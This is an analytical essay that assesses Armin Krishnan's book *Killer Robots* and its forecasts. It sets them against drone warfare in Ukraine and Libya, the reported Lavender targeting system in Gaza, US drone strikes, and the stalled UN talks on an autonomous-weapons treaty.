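The two reports had effects that no academic book on the subject had. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in *Out of the Loop* that *Losing Humanity* had started a "lively and important debate" about whether the weapons were lawful, though Schmitt was one of the report's harshest critics. According to *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Heyns's report led two dozen countries to speak about the subject at the United Nations for the first time. In November 2013, as Human Rights Watch's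 *Shaking the Foundations* records, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms.

As the campaign grew, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch wrote in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that the organisation's own report, *Losing Humanity*, had set off the first widespread public discussion of these weapons. He described the earlier writers collectively, as a "relatively small community of military personnel, scientists, ethicists, and lawyers". Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate* (2014) also presented *Losing Humanity* as the start of the organisation's series of papers. Krishnan therefore appears in the campaign's history mainly in the notes to *Losing Humanity*.

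The legal case for a treaty later gained an argument that owed little to Krishnan. In *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, published about a decade after *Losing Humanity*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that states needed new rules because they disagreed about how the existing ones applied. It quoted a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that some states might develop and use weapons that others considered unlawful.

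## The book's predictions compared with drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting

Krishnan makes his firmest dated forecast in the first chapter of *Killer Robots*. He thought it safe to say that the most advanced armed forces would introduce lethal robots "in larger numbers" within five to ten years, or between 2014 and 2019. He was right if armed drones piloted from the ground count, but wrong if he meant autonomous weapons. His wording allows either reading, because he added that the robots' autonomy was still undetermined.

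The other dated claims in the chapter are mostly official plans or other people's forecasts, and these did worse.

| Claim in the first chapter | Whose claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Four European combat drones, including Britain's Taranis, will enter service in some form between 2010 and 2020 | European developers, as Krishnan reports them | None entered service |
| A third of US combat aircraft will be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground vehicles by 2015 | US Congress, in a 2001 mandate | The US missed both targets |
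| Armies will have no manned tanks or artillery "in a few years" | John Pike, a defence analyst, in 2007 | Crews still operated both in Ukraine |
| Robots will have a major influence on war within two decades | Krishnan, on condition that armies fight the way economies produce | Correct, with several years to spare |

Krishnan trusted procurement plans too much. In 2009, the year the book came out, the Pentagon cancelled its largest robotics project, the $300 billion Future Combat Systems programme. His own forecasts were more accurate than those plans. He warned against expecting too much in the near term, predicted a transformation in the longer term, and put flying robots at least ten years ahead of ground robots. In Ukraine, too, aerial drones changed the fighting long before ground robots did.

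### Necessity and the jammed radio link

Krishnan warned that armies would come to treat autonomous weapons as a military necessity (p. 91). The warning is a forecast about both competition between armies and the legal excuse their governments would offer.

The first widely reported possible use of such a weapon in combat was in Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting the year before, in which forces allied to the Tripoli government pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among the autonomous weapons used, and wrote that these could attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own target, and it gave no evidence of whether the drones had operated autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator must approve each attack.

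Journalists read the passage differently. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) cites coverage in which *The New York Times* reported that a drone "may have acted on its own", *The Verge* asked whether autonomous robots had started killing in war, and *Foreign Policy* announced that killer robots were here. The *Times* wording fits the evidence best, because a drone that can attack without a link may still have had a pilot. Nothing in the case shows that anyone used the drone out of necessity.

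The war in Ukraine is a much better test of the book's predictions. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by a video feed sent over radio, and a jammer near the target can cut that link in the last few hundred metres. Engineers on both sides responded by adding onboard tracking. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software compares each camera image with the one before. It steers the drone to keep the vehicle in the centre of the image, even after the link fails.

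Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in 2025, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of such attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would use about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. In *Book Review*, an assessment of Paddy Walker's *War Without Oversight* (2025) for the Australian Army Research Centre, Hamilton and Wood note Walker's examples from Ukraine of autonomy that helps drones withstand jamming and rely less on radio control. The Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026), a collection from the US military academy at West Point, includes an article by Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko on the "accelerating autonomous arms race" in Ukraine.

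Krishnan was right about the pressure but, so far, less right about where it leads. A drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot has picked is not an autonomous weapon, because a person ordered that attack. *Ten Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes the war as "stealthily ushering in" an age of lethal autonomous weapons. *Lessons from the Drone Wars*, from the defence website SLDinfo, uses terms more carefully. It says that most systems sold as autonomous are automated or work alongside people, and still depend heavily on human oversight. This description fits the common tracking drone better, though some developers are trying to build more autonomous weapons.

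From 2024 both sides in Ukraine also got round the jammers by flying large numbers of drones that trail several kilometres of thin fibre-optic cable. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, and the pilot stays in control to the end. Commanders could choose between software and cable, and they used both, whereas Krishnan's argument assumes that one superior weapon leaves them no choice.

The legal part of the prediction has hardly come up. Neither government needed to plead military necessity for onboard tracking, since no rule forbids it. The worry persisted among lawyers. *Asleep at the Switch*, a 2016 book chapter by Ian Kerr and Katie Szilagyi, presents killer robots as a "force multiplier of military necessity".

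Krishnan's 2013 article for E-International Relations comes closer to what happened than the book does. In it, he expected advanced armies to attack with machines aimed at targets people had already selected, and to pair soldiers with robots of limited autonomy. He also thought machines with such limited abilities would stand little chance against a well-equipped state. Ukraine's cheap drones have destroyed a great deal of Russian armour, so he underestimated what simple software can do once a person has chosen the target.

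### Civilians and insurgents in Gaza

Krishnan suggested on page 99 that machines might never be able to tell a civilian from an armed insurgent. He was writing about robots that observe people through sensors, but the most important evidence since then concerns software that does not observe people directly.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to rate how likely each was to belong to an armed group. At its peak it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 per cent were correct, and then let staff rely on the list. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each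 name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly listed. That is one name in ten, but fewer than two in every thousand of Gaza's residents, an error rate that would look excellent in most uses of machine learning. Because militants are a small part of the population, even a rare mistake, repeated across millions of people, wrongly lists many innocent people, and better sensors would not remove this problem.

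The 90 per cent figure may also overstate how accurately the system identified lawful targets. The officers were checking whether a person had a connection to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Abraham reported that the software sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

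The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the software is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must verify each target independently. It has published no error rate, so the only source for the 10 per cent figure is anonymous officers. Applying Arkin's test of whether machines do better than people would also require an error rate for analysts working without the software, and there is no such figure.

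Lavender is AI-enabled targeting with a human in the loop, at least formally. A 20-second check is a weak safeguard because people tend to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. Human Rights Watch made this point in 2012, quoting Peter Asaro on "automation bias". Krishnan's pessimism about distinguishing combatants from civilians therefore holds up well, though for a different reason from his. The reported errors in Gaza came from weak inferences from data and hurried human approval. Whether a robot's camera could make the distinction remains largely untested.

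His optimistic prediction about precision was less accurate. In the 2013 article he imagined a tiny drone that would find one person by face or DNA and kill them "with no collateral damage". Abraham's sources said that software picked out individuals, but the army often bombed them at home with unguided bombs, so selecting a specific target did not limit the harm to people nearby. They also said that early in the war the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant.

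### Readiness to use force

Krishnan suggests on page 150 that states with robotic forces might behave more aggressively. The evidence on this comes from drones with human pilots, so it is relevant to the effect of removing risk to soldiers but has little bearing on autonomy.

American practice supports Krishnan. Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations counted 542 drone strikes under President Barack Obama, mainly in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where the US was not openly at war and sending troops would have been costly. In Robohub's *Robots, soldiers and cyborgs* (2014), Krishnan put the number of people killed by American drones at 3,000 or more. These totals cannot show how many attacks the US would have made without drones. It fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, before it had armed drones.

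In the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg describes a "moral hazard" in which leaders who see drones as cheap may enter more confrontations. But in war games he ran with military officers and other national security professionals, players whose side lost a drone escalated less than players who lost a crewed aircraft. This is consistent with the best-known real case, in which Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019 and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike. Trump said that a pilot's death would have made a big difference.

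Drones may make small uses of force more common but each one easier to contain. Lin-Greenberg calls the trends "probabilistic rather than deterministic", and a leader could still provoke a large war by using drones to attack a new kind of target.

Russia's war in Ukraine, the biggest of the period, does not fit Krishnan's suggestion. Russia invaded in 2022 with well over 100,000 soldiers and kept fighting through enormous losses. Drones later reduced some of the danger to troops, as CSIS's *Lessons from the Ukraine Conflict* observes, but the decision to invade did not depend on them. Krishnan's claim is plausible for raids and targeted killings, but nobody has shown that it holds for wars.

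### Agency and human-level machines

Krishnan wrote on page 105 that it would be absurd to hold a robot responsible for a crime, because any robot built in the next 10 to 20 years would be "too dumb" to have intentions or real agency. That period ends between 2019 and 2029.

This failed early as a forecast about AI. General-purpose models in 2026 write software, prove new theorems and carry out tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, choosing the steps for themselves. That is agency in the practical sense, whether or not the models are conscious. Krishnan also expected machine intelligence to stay specific to the task a machine was built for, and he repeated this in 2013. That was wrong too, since the same model can now draft a contract and debug a program.

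Krishnan's predictions about weapons have held up better. The tracking software in a cheap attack drone follows a patch of an image without any understanding of war. A small, disposable aircraft can carry little computing power, and jamming can cut its link to a data centre. The most capable AI in military use is therefore more likely to be in a headquarters than in a munition. Krishnan's legal point also stands, because the ability to plan does not make a model something a court could usefully punish.

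Krishnan's book also relayed a forecast of human-level robots by 2030, and in 2013 he relayed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's similar date of 2029. Neither date has arrived. Both now look far more reasonable for software than they did in 2009, and more accurate than Krishnan's own caution, but 2030 still looks early for a robot that could replace an infantry soldier.

### Law and ethics as obstacles

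The publisher's description of *Killer Robots*, which Krishnan may not have written, says that engineers will "no doubt" overcome the technical problems and that legal and ethical concerns are likely to be the greatest obstacles. Soon after publication, Krishnan told an interviewer that he saw no serious legal barrier to robotic weapons, even ones that made their own targeting decisions, and that the harder questions were ethical.

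In the first years after the book, the obstacles to autonomous military robots were mainly technical and financial. In the 2014 Robohub article, Krishnan called progress "surprisingly slow". Humanoid prototypes lacked a portable power source and were not intelligent enough for anything beyond limited non-combat work, and the Pentagon was short of money. He added that the US military had promised never to take people out of the decision loop completely, which he attributed to the unpredictability of advanced AI. Even without a treaty, commanders have reasons to avoid a weapon they cannot control.

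No treaty specific to autonomous weapons was in force at the start of December 2026. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for a binding agreement by 2026. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. The expert group working under the convention had until the end of 2026 to complete its work on a possible instrument.

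That majority matters less because it excludes some of the states that build the weapons. Ali and Ramamurthy (2025), in *Humanity at the Crossroads*, list the United States, Britain and Russia as opponents of new rules. All three maintain that the existing laws of war are enough. They are also investing in autonomous weapons, as are China, Israel and South Korea. Hamilton and Wood, summarising Walker, write that the principles agreed in international meetings have had little practical effect, partly because nobody has settled how to apply them.

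US policy has also been permissive. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, within days of the publication of *Losing Humanity*, and revised it in January 2023. The directive did not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It did require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials had to review many such weapons before development and again before use.

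Law and ethics have slowed deployment less than the publisher's description implies, but they probably help explain why governments keep a person in the approval process and say so publicly. Walker gives them more weight, concluding that unsupervised weapons could not meet legal and operational expectations even if engineers could build them. Hamilton and Wood reply that armies are mostly buying machines with narrow autonomous functions and a human in or on the loop. A rule against fully autonomous weapons would not affect most of those machines.

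### Cheap drones and lists of names

Krishnan wrote in the first chapter that falling costs were putting robots within reach of many nations, and he later discussed swarms of tiny machines. But he mostly pictured expensive aircraft in the hands of rich armies, with the swarms in a more distant future. The drones that changed the war in Ukraine cost a few hundred dollars each and used parts from the hobby market. By 2024, workshops were making more than a million of them a year. SLDinfo calls this a move from "exquisite scarcity" to "intelligent mass".

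Krishnan also underestimated the risk that armed groups would use robotic weapons. He told the same interviewer that terrorists tend to stick with methods that work and that robotic terrorism was still hypothetical, though he accepted that someone could convert a commercial device. By 2017, Islamic State was dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters over Mosul.

Targeting software is the larger gap in the book's predictions. The first chapter does quote Gordon Johnson, a Pentagon robotics analyst, who expected some robots to be bodiless "software intelligent agents". But Krishnan's own definition requires a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them, and a program that gives an officer a list of names does neither. The United States, like Israel, has used targeting software. In 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped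 to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

Krishnan came close to describing a problem with AI-enabled targeting when he told an interviewer that people might remain "in the loop" in name while their real role shrank to supervising many machines at once. He was thinking of teams of robots, but an analyst at a desk can also be in the loop only in name, even when no robot is involved.

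Krishnan later turned his attention away from robots. In 2014 he predicted that demand for Predator-type drones would fall because they could not survive against modern air defences. The Houthis later shot down many Reapers over Yemen, which supports his prediction. He accepted that robots with strong AI might be possible within 20 years but doubted that they would be useful or lawful, and he thought the Pentagon's efforts to enhance soldiers' bodies and brains were more worrying than its robots. In *Fifth Generation Warfare*, Krishnan (2024) turned to the struggle to dominate what he calls the "human domain" and treated the war in Ukraine as an example of it.
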